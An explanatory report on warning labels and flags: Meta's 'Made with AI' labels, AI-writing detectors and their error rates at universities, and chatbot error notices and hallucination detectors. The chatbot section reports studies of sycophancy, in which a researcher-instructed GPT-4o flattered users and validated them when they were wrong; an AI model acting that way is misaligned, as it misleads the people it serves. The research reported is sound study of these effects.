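Meta introduced its label after a dispute about a video. In 2023, a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden that someone had edited to suggest inappropriate behaviour. Meta's rules on manipulated media did not cover it because the editor had not used AI. In February 2024, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommended labelling misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), the company began labelling a wider range of content in May 2024, when it detected industry-standard signals of AI in a file or users declared that they had used AI.

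Photographers soon objected to Instagram's "Made with AI" label. Peter Yan asked the head of Instagram why it appeared on his real photograph of Mount Fuji, and said he had only cleaned up some spots in Photoshop. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) explains that he had removed a rubbish bin with a generative AI tool. The label was correct in the narrow sense that he had used AI to edit the photograph, but anyone who took it to mean that the mountain was invented would have been wrong.

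For *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as 'Made With AI'* (2024), PetaPixel removed a speck of dust from a photograph of Istanbul with Photoshop's Generative Fill, and Instagram labelled the picture. When the reporters removed the same speck with three older tools, the result looked the same but got no label. They also tried other tools and image generators.

| Uploaded image | "Made with AI" label? |
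|---|---|
| Photograph with a speck removed by Generative Fill | Yes |
| Photograph extended at the edges by Generative Expand | Yes |
| Photograph with a lamppost removed by Lightroom's Generative Remove | No |
| Photograph edited with Photoshop's Sky Replacement | No |
| Image generated by DALL-E | Yes |
| Image generated by the online version of Stable Diffusion | No |
| Image generated by Meta's own tool | Yes |
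| Screenshot of an image generated by Meta's tool | No |

The pattern follows the metadata, because Generative Fill added a C2PA record to the file and Generative Remove, which Adobe was still testing, did not. Instagram was in effect detecting which software a photographer had used, which was a poor measure of how much of the picture was real. A stricter threshold could not have fixed this, because the signal was the same whether the software had removed a speck of dust or invented a whole scene.

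Adobe, which makes Photoshop and co-founded C2PA, argued that platforms should label an image AI-made only if AI had generated all of it. It wanted readers to be able to open the full record of changes for edited photographs.

### Whether "AI info" still informs

In July 2024, Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info". In a later case study for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Meta explained that the old label had surprised creators by appearing on content with minor edits. The new wording did not change which images got a label. In September, Meta announced that it would move the label into the post's menu for content that AI had only edited, but keep it visible on fully generated content. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) describes this as an attempt to make the label less punishing for photographers.

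"AI info" is harder to call false than "Made with AI", mainly because it claims less. Suppose 60 of 100 labelled images are fully generated and 40 are real photographs with small AI edits. Readers who take "Made with AI" to mean "fully generated" are wrong about 40 of them. "AI info" is accurate for all 100, but the chance that a given image is fully generated is still 60%. The new wording reduced complaints about false alarms but didn't help readers tell the two kinds of image apart. Moving the label for edited images did help, provided the metadata correctly recorded whether AI had made the picture or only changed it.

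Readers could also tap "AI info" to learn more, but hardly any did. Meta published figures for 29 days in October 2024:

| App | Times a label appeared | Times a user acted on a label | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Over 380 billion | Over 26 million | 1 in 15,000 |
| Instagram | Over 1 trillion | Over 60 million | 1 in 17,000 |
| Threads | Over 150 million | Over 480,000 | 1 in 300 |

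By comparison, Chrome users asked for an explanation of 1.6% of certificate warnings. The comparison is rough, because a browser warning blocks the page, while Meta counted a label as viewed whenever it appeared on the screen. Some people will also have read the label's two words and felt no need for more. But very few readers will see any detail they have to tap to open.

Labels were much rarer on Threads, and users there acted on them about 50 times as often. This is consistent with habituation, although Threads also has different users and content.

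The label's vagueness was still a problem in 2026. Hypebeast's *Instagram Is Testing Voluntary "AI Creator" Labels* contrasts a new optional label for whole accounts with the older "AI info" label, which told readers only that a creator "may" have used AI.

### A penalty for leaving the label off

On 2 December 2026, Meta began to penalise creators who omit the now-required labels on AI-generated images, video and audio that people could reasonably mistake for real. If Meta detects such a post without a label, it stops recommending the post, Sunnetci reports in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (2026). The account's existing followers can still see it. Accounts that repeatedly omit labels can lose recommendations for everything they post. Hutchinson reports the same rule for Facebook Pages in *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (2026).

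The main addition is still images. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) notes that the earlier requirement covered only realistic video and audio, and that the label now reads "AI content". MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reports that Instagram had already begun limiting the reach of accounts built around an AI-generated person if they lacked a profile label.

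As written, Instagram's rule avoids the mistake of 2024, when Meta labelled real photographs as made with AI. KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules* (2026) lists beauty filters, background blur and colour correction among the minor edits that need no label. But Meta still depends on metadata to detect AI, and creators must judge for themselves which edits count as minor.

A cautious creator has good reason to label too much. Let *q* be the chance that Meta will treat an unlabelled post as undisclosed AI content, *L* the views that the creator would then lose, and *A* the views that a label would cost by putting people off. Labelling is the better choice when

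*q* > *A* / *L*

Meta does not reduce the reach of labelled posts, so *A* includes only the audience's reaction. If a restriction would lose the creator 50,000 views and a label would lose 1,000, the creator should add a label whenever *q* is above 2%. Near that cut-off, about 49 in 50 such labels would go on posts that Meta would have left alone. The penalty for repeated omissions increases *L* further, which lowers the cut-off.

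Photographers who care about their reputation have a higher *A*, but they may also accept a false label. If Meta restricts a real photograph by mistake, the photographer can request a review or add the false label. KBY Technologies cites an estimate that most reviews should finish within a few days. That may be too late for a news picture, so the false label could be the better commercial choice. It would also look like a voluntary disclosure, and if Meta counted it as one, its records would show a correct detection instead of a false alarm.

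Hutchinson expects that stricter enforcement of AI labeling could produce more false positives (*Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, 2026), and Instagram acknowledges that its systems "may not always get this right". Harrison Dupré, by contrast, doubts that Meta will enforce the labeling rule effectively (*Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Meta has not said how many accounts it expects to restrict.

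The rule will have less effect on people who set out to deceive, since they can strip the metadata, as a screenshot did in 2024. The extra labels will therefore come mostly from honest or nervous creators, making a label a weaker sign that a post is misleading. China's rules discourage such over-labelling by also penalising labels on human work.

Even before the penalty, some companies said they would rather apply too many AI labels than too few, according to the Partnership on AI's *10 Things You Should Know About Disclosing AI Content*. One platform reported that most AI edits were cosmetic or artistic, and another that many creators did not know they had used AI. Instagram's new notice before posting should help those creators, because it shows them which signals the app has found in their file.

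Meta also faces criticism for failing to label AI-generated content. The Oversight Board (2026) decided that the company should have put a "High Risk AI" label on a post that could have misled the public on an important matter at a critical time.

Instagram has also started to mark some pictures as real. Its "camera capture" label confirms that someone took a photograph or video with a camera, but so far it works only with Instagram's own camera. In 2024, PetaPixel had suggested labelling authentic images. Like "TRUE" stamps on headlines, the label may lead viewers to trust unlabelled items less, including real pictures from professional cameras. Instagram tells users that a post without the label is not necessarily AI-generated.

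### How AI-writing detectors score an essay

A detector of AI writing has no metadata to read, so it must judge the words themselves. Early detectors relied heavily on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the *N* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each based on the words before it, then

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*N*)

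A text in which every word had a probability of 1 in 10 would have a perplexity of 10, and if each probability were 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Language models tend to choose probable words, so low perplexity counts as evidence of AI. *At a Loss for Words* (Parihar, 2026) similarly describes the detector that the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin introduced in 2023 as looking for writing that is consistent where human writing would be unpredictable.

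Newer detectors are themselves language models trained on examples of human and AI writing. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes one, Pangram, which splits a text into segments and estimates the probability that each is AI-written. Pangram then gives the whole text a score and a label, which may be "mixed".

The first detectors of AI-written text were inaccurate. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI-written texts in the company's own tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If one text in ten were AI-written, about three-quarters of the texts it flagged would be human-written. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

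Also in 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, and nearly every essay was flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren, probably because people writing in a second language use a smaller range of words and so produce more predictable text. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the average share flagged fell to about 12%.

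### Error rates of current detectors

Detectors now make far fewer mistakes on purely human writing. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two leading detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human-written texts and 200 generated by recent models. Both detectors classified all 400 correctly. Even with no errors on 200 human texts, though, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1.5%. The human texts were research abstracts, encyclopedia pages, news articles and Reddit posts, and included no student essays.

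*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on application essays from before the release of ChatGPT, which applicants must have written without it. Both detectors very rarely labeled these essays "AI". But Pangram's false-alarm rate rose sharply when "mixed" verdicts also counted as AI use. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when "mixed" verdicts counted and the researchers also accepted lower-confidence verdicts. A university that accuses applicants based on "mixed" verdicts therefore can't rely on the error rate for "AI" verdicts.

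Light AI editing causes the most trouble for detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) measured how many abstracts of published papers the detectors flagged before and after AI lightly edited them.

| Abstracts | Flagged by GPTZero | Flagged by Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015, original | 0% | 0% |
| 2013–2015, lightly edited with AI | 38% | 64% |
| 2023–2025, original | 8.9% | 14.9% |
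| 2023–2025, lightly edited with AI | 49% | 80% |

Some people who wrote the recent originals may have used AI, so the figures for those texts are not false-alarm rates. The older abstracts are a cleaner test. Neither detector flagged any of the older originals, but Pangram flagged nearly two-thirds of them after a light edit. Whether those flags are false alarms depends on the university's rules. If students may use AI to polish their English, flagging a polished essay is wrong in the same way as labelling a photograph with a speck removed "Made with AI".

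Deliberate cheating was much harder to detect. The same researchers had AI rewrite the abstracts completely, then ran them through a "humanizer", software that disguises AI text. The detectors caught fewer than 4% of them.

A second detector provides only a limited check. The newspaper researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated and 500 that it had classed as human. GPTZero classed 108 of the first 500 as human and 10 of the second 500 as AI or mixed. Requiring both detectors to agree should reduce false accusations, but both may wrongly flag the work of a student whose style is unusually predictable.

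### What a flag is worth as evidence

Suppose students submit 10,000 essays, and AI wrote 10% of them. A detector catches 90% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 900 AI-written essays and 90 human ones, so its PPV is about 0.91. If AI wrote only 1% of the essays, the same detector flags 90 AI-written essays and 99 human ones. Its PPV falls to about 0.48, and more than half of the students it flags are innocent.

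The light edits and humanizers described above can lower the PPV even when cheating is common:

| What the 10,000 essays contain | Correct flags | Wrong flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% AI-written | 900 | 90 | 0.91 |
| 1% AI-written | 90 | 99 | 0.48 |
| 10% AI-written, all disguised, with 4% caught | 40 | 90 | 0.31 |
| 10% AI-written and 20% with permitted light edits, of which 38% are flagged | 900 | 830 | 0.52 |

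The PPV a university needs depends on what it does after a flag. If punishing an innocent student does nine times as much harm as punishing a guilty one does good, punishment on the flag alone is justified only if the PPV exceeds 0.9. Only the PPV in the first row exceeds 0.9, and it does so narrowly.

A teacher can treat the flag as a reason to look further, for example by reading earlier drafts or asking the student to explain the argument. These checks are weaker than those in the alarm experiments, where an image always showed the truth. A student who kept no drafts may have no way to prove they wrote the essay.

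The risk also builds up over a degree. If each of 40 essays had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, about a third of honest students would get at least one. The errors are probably not independent, since a student's style changes slowly. Fewer students would then get a false flag, but some would get several, and a teacher might mistake the repeated flags for stronger evidence of AI use.

### Universities that switched detectors off

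Several universities rejected detectors because of false accusations. Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's detector in August 2023. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) quotes the university's estimate from that month that about 750 of the 75,000 papers it had submitted in 2022 could have been wrongly labelled. Yale's teaching centre "doesn't endorse the use of AI detection software", and Cornell considers such technology unlikely to be a workable solution.

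Washington State University cancelled its AI-detector contract in February 2026. The detector had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, and a university memo estimated that almost 1,500 had probably been wrongly flagged. Like Vanderbilt's figure, this estimate assumes a 1% false-alarm rate and isn't based on an investigation of the flags, and neither figure gives the share of flags that were correct (the PPV).

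Hearing results are more direct evidence that the flags were inadequate. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached Washington State's hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. These findings show that the boards did not accept a score as proof, and that students went through hearings on evidence that could not support a case. Some of the cleared students may have been guilty, since a board can clear a student for lack of proof.

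The accuracy of AI detectors was also a concern in South Africa, where ITWeb spoke to nine universities. Some had stopped using detectors and one had never adopted them, according to *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026). *Why universities are turning off the ‘AI polygraph’* (Davison, 2026) describes a growing number of institutions switching detectors off.

Other universities in South Africa kept detectors as part of a broader approach to academic integrity, and many stressed that a score could not be conclusive evidence of misconduct. This position is easier to defend now than in 2023, because the best detectors rarely flag unaided human writing. It works only if teachers look for other evidence, which a teacher with 100 essays to mark may not do.

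Some universities have recently dropped or reviewed Turnitin's tools for reasons that had little to do with false alarms, so counting these cases as a reaction to false accusations would exaggerate how much the errors mattered. Arcadia University let its contract for Turnitin's AI detector lapse in June 2026 because of new contract terms, according to its page *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026). Southampton declined to renew with Turnitin in a dispute over the use of students' work to train AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026). Turnitin denies the accusations. In November, Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026) reported that University College London had joined the British universities reviewing their use of the company's tools.

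### Withdrawal is not a declining response

A cry-wolf effect would show in how individual teachers respond to flags, so switching off a detector is not one, even when false alarms are the reason. A university that withdraws a detector makes one decision for everyone, as the FAA did when it restricted altitude warnings at Guam, and it may do so while its teachers still trust the flags. It can even withdraw the detector because teachers trust it too much, since a false flag does most harm when a teacher believes it. Meta likewise changed its label's wording because photographers complained, which does not show that Instagram users had stopped believing the label.

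The detector studies measured how often the software was wrong, not how teachers reacted to its mistakes. A university with records of flags and hearings could test for a cry-wolf effect by comparing teachers before and after a hearing board cleared one of their students. It would be good evidence of the effect if those teachers then followed up fewer flags than colleagues who had no student cleared, and if the flags they did not pursue included some on essays that later proved to be AI-written. The comparison would have to allow for teachers who had become better at recognising a weak case.

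Switching off detection software also leaves teachers to rely on their own suspicions. These can be wrong too, and may fall most often on the same plain, predictable prose that early detectors wrongly flagged. Since nobody keeps a count of these suspicions, a university cannot easily tell whether switching off the software has reduced false accusations.

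## Warnings in chatbots that an answer may be wrong

A mistake in a chatbot's answer usually reads as smoothly as the correct sentences around it. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), 419 people rated the truthfulness of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to be accurate, slightly wrong or badly wrong. They rated the accurate answers highest, the slightly wrong ones lower and the badly wrong ones lowest. People can therefore detect some errors without help, but they most need warnings about the small ones.

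Chatbot warnings come in three main designs. A standing notice is a fixed message that the system can make mistakes. Expressed doubt is wording within an answer, such as "I'm not sure, but". A claim-level flag marks a particular name, date or statement that software has rated as likely to be wrong.

### Standing notices

A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes appears with every answer, right or wrong. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 1, so its positive predictive value (PPV) equals the base rate of errors. If 5% of answers contain an error, 5% of the notices appear beside one. The notice may remind people that errors happen, but it cannot help them choose which answer to check. A correct answer doesn't prove the notice false, because the notice is only a warning that mistakes are possible. Habituation is therefore a more likely problem than a cry-wolf effect.

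*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". In the trial, 186 medical students each read three case histories and chose between two diagnoses for each case. The students then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. They changed 15.3% of diagnoses without the notice and 15.9% with it.

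The researchers' explanation for the result is that the students gave ChatGPT's advice so little weight that the notice could hardly reduce it. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that includes both a halving and a doubling of the odds of a change. Because every case history fitted both diagnoses, the trial measured willingness to take advice, not whether the notice prevented mistakes.

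Google also puts disclaimers in its chatbot, Gemini, and warns in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* that Gemini can present inaccurate information as factual. O'Donnell reports in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* that medical disclaimers have become less common. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, told O'Donnell that dropping them makes people less worried about false advice and so increases use. That could happen only if the disclaimers had been affecting people, and Kıyak's trial found no sign that a general notice does.

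### Banners on a flattering chatbot

A more explicit notice can change what people think of a chatbot. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when those users are wrong. In the trial, 2,610 participants each had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a real conflict with another person. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

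One group saw no banner. A second group saw a banner above the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human". A third group saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth group's banner added that this harms people's relationships and well-being. The table gives the difference between each banner group and the no-banner group, in standard deviations.

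| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Likelihood of using it again | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | Not significant | Not significant | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Flattery | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.08 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Flattery and its harms | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

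The two explicit banners lowered trust but did not reliably change how people judged their own behaviour. The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests, because the effects were nearly the same size. Both banners lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was statistically significant, and people's belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09, which was not. The confidence intervals for that belief include reductions of up to about 0.20, which is more than the 0.15 that Ibrahim's group had set beforehand as the smallest effect worth having. The evidence on willingness to repair the conflict is firmer, since the longest banner is unlikely to have increased it by more than 0.09.

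People probably believed the banners despite these weak effects, since every reply was flattering and their opinion of the chatbot fell. The researchers suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood and cared for, and no banner reduced those feelings. A more basic problem is that someone who knows a chatbot may wrongly side with them still does not know whether they were in the wrong.

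*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Participants read a general warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. In a second study, a more specific warning also named the side the chatbot was supposed to argue for. The specific warning told people which way to correct their judgement, which the flattery banners could not do. But Ibrahim and colleagues cite other research in which warning labels did not stop flattering chatbots from making people overconfident about politics.

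### Doubt in the wording of an answer

Expressed doubt can vary from one answer to the next, unlike a standing notice. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from what they believed was an AI search engine, which got four questions right and four wrong. They could follow its links or search the internet. In two groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

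| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Desire to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

When a chatbot expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it significantly less and their accuracy rose by almost nine percentage points. Impersonal expressions of doubt had weaker effects that were not significant. First-person doubt also made people less keen to use the chatbot, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid such wording.

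The researchers assigned the doubt at random, and half of the answers were wrong whether or not they expressed doubt. Participants received no feedback that could have taught them this. Those in the first-person group were about equally accurate on doubtful answers (75.7%) and on the rest (73.6%), so the phrases seem to have made them more careful in general. They searched the internet for 34% of the doubtful answers, compared with 23% of the others.

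General caution helped because the system was wrong half the time, while people without the AI were right about 74% of the time. Users therefore had good reason to prefer their own research. If the system had answered 95% of such questions correctly, abandoning its answers would usually have been a mistake. As chatbots become more accurate, expressions of doubt will help only if they appear mainly on wrong answers.

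Impersonal doubt may also have made people slightly more likely to agree with the answers given without it. People in that group agreed with 70.9% of the doubtful answers and 84.7% of the others, while people who saw no doubt at all agreed with 80.9%. This resembles the implied truth effect, although Kim and colleagues did not test the difference between 84.7% and 80.9%.

A chatbot's wording can be a poor guide to its accuracy. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that the language models of the time systematically failed to convey their uncertainty. A developer can instead show a separate confidence estimate, and Warren, Eser and colleagues tested several ways of doing so in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Each of 5,151 American adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some screenshots had a confidence indicator, such as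 "85%" or "30%", which was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers shown with a high-confidence indicator at 3.77 on average, and those shown with a low-confidence indicator at 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect answers 3.62. The arbitrary indicator influenced people about as much as whether the answer was correct, and neither influenced them much. After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust.

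Trust fell somewhat more among people who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence. Warren's group also held eight interviews, in which people generally found unnecessary doubt confusing but acceptable, whereas a confident error would put them off the system. One said, "I'll be very mad". In alarm terms, they minded misses more than false alarms, while false alarms did more harm in the experiment by Dixon's group. But the interviewees were imagining a single mistake, and they might feel differently after repeated unnecessary doubt.

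The interviewees also disagreed about what a confidence figure meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so she would not need to check it herself. Even a correct figure of 85% could mislead someone who read it that way.

### How software flags a particular claim

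One way to find doubtful claims is to ask the model the same question several times. If it invents a different answer each time, it probably does not know. Kuhn and colleagues in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues in 2024 developed this idea into a measure called semantic entropy. The software collects several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. In a simple version, if *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*,

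semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

If ten answers all give the same birth year, the entropy is 0. If five give one year, three give another and two give a third, the entropy is about 1.03, and the software might flag the claim.

Repeated sampling is slow, and it misses errors that the model makes consistently. *SpanUQ* (2026), a paper on another way to measure uncertainty, calls this a blind spot, because the uncertainty score is lowest when the model repeats the same false claim in every sample.

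Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, took a faster approach. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a long list of numbers called activations for each one. The researchers trained a small classifier, or probe, to recognise patterns in the activations that accompany invented details:

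1. They had language models write thousands of long answers full of names, dates and citations.
2. They used another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to search the web for each detail and label it as supported or not.
3. They trained the probe to predict these labels from the activations.
4. When the model wrote a new answer, the probe scored each token as it appeared, and the highest score within a name or date became the score for that detail.

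The simplest probe computes the probability that a token belongs to an invented detail as

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

where **h** is the list of activations, **w** and *b* are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A more accurate version also makes small adjustments to the language model itself.

A probe can raise a flag while the user is still reading, but a single odd token may set it off. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested a rule that sounds an alarm only after 16 or 64 flagged tokens in a row, much like the delay on a hospital monitor. With false alarms held to 5%, the rule allowed a lower threshold, which flagged more tokens, but the first alarm came no earlier. The alarm has to wait for the full run of flagged tokens, and by then the reader may have passed the mistake.

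In the third method, software splits an answer into separate claims, searches for outside evidence on each one and compares the claim with that evidence. This can catch errors that the model repeats confidently, but a single sentence may contain many claims, each needing several searches.

Google offered the public a version of this in Gemini, as a button labelled "Double-check response". Statements were highlighted in green if a Google search found similar content, and in orange if it found different content or nothing relevant. Statements were left unhighlighted if too little information was available or if they were not meant as factual claims. According to Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, Gemini displayed the check's progress and explained the colours in a pop-up.

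The orange category combined contradictory evidence with a lack of relevant pages. The first is a good reason to doubt a claim, but the second may only mean that the subject is obscure. Readers who took orange to mean "false" would have seen many false alarms on obscure subjects.

Google's later help page *View related sources from Gemini Apps* describes a "Sources" button under some answers. The reader has to compare the answer with the linked evidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, but it also cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support a claim.

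### Why better models make each flag less credible

Suppose a detector catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If 5% of 1,000 claims are false, it flags 40 of the 50 false claims and 95 of the 950 true ones, so its PPV is about 0.30. If a better model makes errors in only 1% of claims, the detector flags eight of the ten false claims and 99 of the 990 true ones, and its PPV falls to about 0.07. Errors fall from 50 to 10, but flags fall only from 135 to 107.

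The relationship is easier to see in odds, the ratio of correct flags to wrong ones. With base rate *b*, hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*,

odds that a flag is correct = (*b* / (1 − *b*)) × (*H* / *F*)

When *b* falls from 5% to 1%, the first term shrinks by a factor of about 5.2. To keep the PPV at 0.30 with the same hit rate, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.9%. Without such a reduction, each flag becomes less credible as the model improves.

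The detectors that Obeso's group tested fall far short of that standard. The table shows how informative a flag would be, given their measured error rates. The semantic entropy and probe figures are for long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, and the web-search figures are for Wikipedia passages in which the researchers had planted errors.

| Method | False details flagged | True details flagged | PPV if 5% are false | PPV if 1% are false |
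|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 39% | 10% | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Best probe | 72% | 10% | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Web search with Claude 4 Sonnet | 81% | 16% | 0.21 | 0.05 |

These comparisons are rough because the web-search method was tested on different material and also supplied the labels for judging the other two. A human checker agreed with 84% of those labels in a sample of 50, so some of the probe's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels. All the models are now old, and newer ones may be better at checking claims. Obeso and colleagues considered their probes too unreliable for practical use.

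Longer answers are more likely to contain a false alarm. If an answer contains 20 true claims and each has an independent 10% chance of being falsely flagged, the chance that at least one is flagged is 88%. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1.9%, about a third of such answers would contain a flag. Users would get used to seeing flags on correct answers.

A flag with a low PPV can still be useful, because users can often check a claim before acting on it. At a PPV of 0.30, checking is worthwhile if the benefit of finding a real error is more than about 3.4 times the effort of checking, and at 0.07, more than about 13 times. A patient should still check a flagged drug dose, but somebody settling a pub quiz argument might reasonably ignore the flag.

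The arithmetic holds only if the detector works equally well on a better model, which may not be true. Obeso's group found that probes did worse on text from larger models than from smaller ones. Better models may also make fewer obvious errors, leaving a higher proportion of convincing ones.

Software can also act on a suspected problem without asking the user to judge it, as browsers do when they block a page. Obeso and colleagues had a model stop and decline to answer when the probe's score rose too high. This made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

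### How people respond to flags

Flags on uncertain passages can help people find errors, but they can also make people doubt correct information. Warren and colleagues describe one study in which highlighting parts of an answer according to their factual accuracy made the answer easier to check and increased trust. In another, highlighting uncertain parts reduced reliance on wrong answers but also led people to reject more correct ones.

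None of these studies varied how often a chatbot's flags were wrong. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) came closer, with an experiment on software that looked for dangerous images. Each of 364 participants played a military operator or a social media moderator and watched the software classify 14 images. For most participants, it made one mistake, flagging a harmless image as dangerous. Trust depended on when the mistake came and how serious it was, as well as on accuracy. People might therefore trust two systems with the same PPV differently. But participants saw at most one false alarm, and the researchers measured trust with a questionnaire after the last image, so the experiment could not show whether people would ignore a later, correct flag.

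In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) followed 45 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude for two weeks. After each answer, a browser extension sent the conversation to a second model, by default from a different company, which checked for 14 kinds of problem, including possible invented facts, overconfidence, flattery and human-like claims about itself by the chatbot. The extension recorded the second model's verdicts without showing them in the first week, then displayed them under each answer in the second.

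The reviewing model flagged 43.9% of the chatbot's answers in the second week. Of the flags that users rated, they found 67% helpful, but a helpful flag is not necessarily correct, and the researchers paid users for ratings. Users found 80% of the flags for overconfidence helpful, compared with 42% of those for human-like language, which some users wanted from the chatbot. Some flags were wrong because the reviewing model could not see that the chatbot had searched the web or read an uploaded file.

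Showing the flags had little recorded effect on users' behaviour. Users asked for sources, checked facts or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of hidden flags and 10.8% of visible ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. They may have checked some answers elsewhere, where the extension could not record it, but they reported less checking of several kinds during the second week. Only the drop in seeking other viewpoints was statistically significant. Flags were visible for only about a week, and Elangovan's group calls for longer studies to test whether users keep paying attention.

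Some users seem to have left the checking to the extension. One wrote after the study, "Without it, I sometimes don't think to check." Another said the "No issues detected" message "makes me trust the information more". *SpanUQ* also warns that readers may assume the unhighlighted parts of an answer have been checked. With the detector in the worked example and a 5% error rate, about 1.2% of unflagged claims are false. If errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims and no flags still has about a one in five chance of containing at least one mistake.

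## Where the comparison with alarms holds and where it fails

Nurses and air traffic controllers work under different conditions from most people who see content flags. The table compares the eight kinds of warning on the points most likely to affect how people respond.

| Warning | Who receives it | Duty to respond | Do they learn it was false? | Can they cross-check? | Who pays for a false alarm | What silence is taken to mean |
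|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Nurses | Yes | Usually, at the bedside | Yes, by looking at the patient | Nurses, in time, and patients who wait | The patient is stable |
| Collision alert | Controllers | Yes | Usually, within minutes | Yes, from their own view of the traffic | Controllers, in interruptions | Little, since they keep watching |
| Tornado warning | The public | No, only advice | Sometimes | Hardly, in the time available | Households, in time and disruption | No tornado is expected |
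| Browser warning | Web users | No, but they must choose before going on | Sometimes | Rarely | Users and the site's owner | The site is safe |
| Fact-check flag | Readers | No | Seldom | Yes, but it takes effort | Readers who reject a true claim, and its author | Perhaps that someone has checked the post |
| AI label | Readers | No | Seldom | Hardly, by eye | Creators, and readers who reject a true claim | The image is real, or even the claim is true |
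| AI flag on human work | Readers or teachers | Teachers may have to follow it up | The creator knows at once, others may not | Partly, from drafts or original files | The photographer or student | A person made the work |
| Chatbot warning | Users | No | Only if they check | Yes, by searching | Users, in needless checks | The claim is sound |

### What carries over

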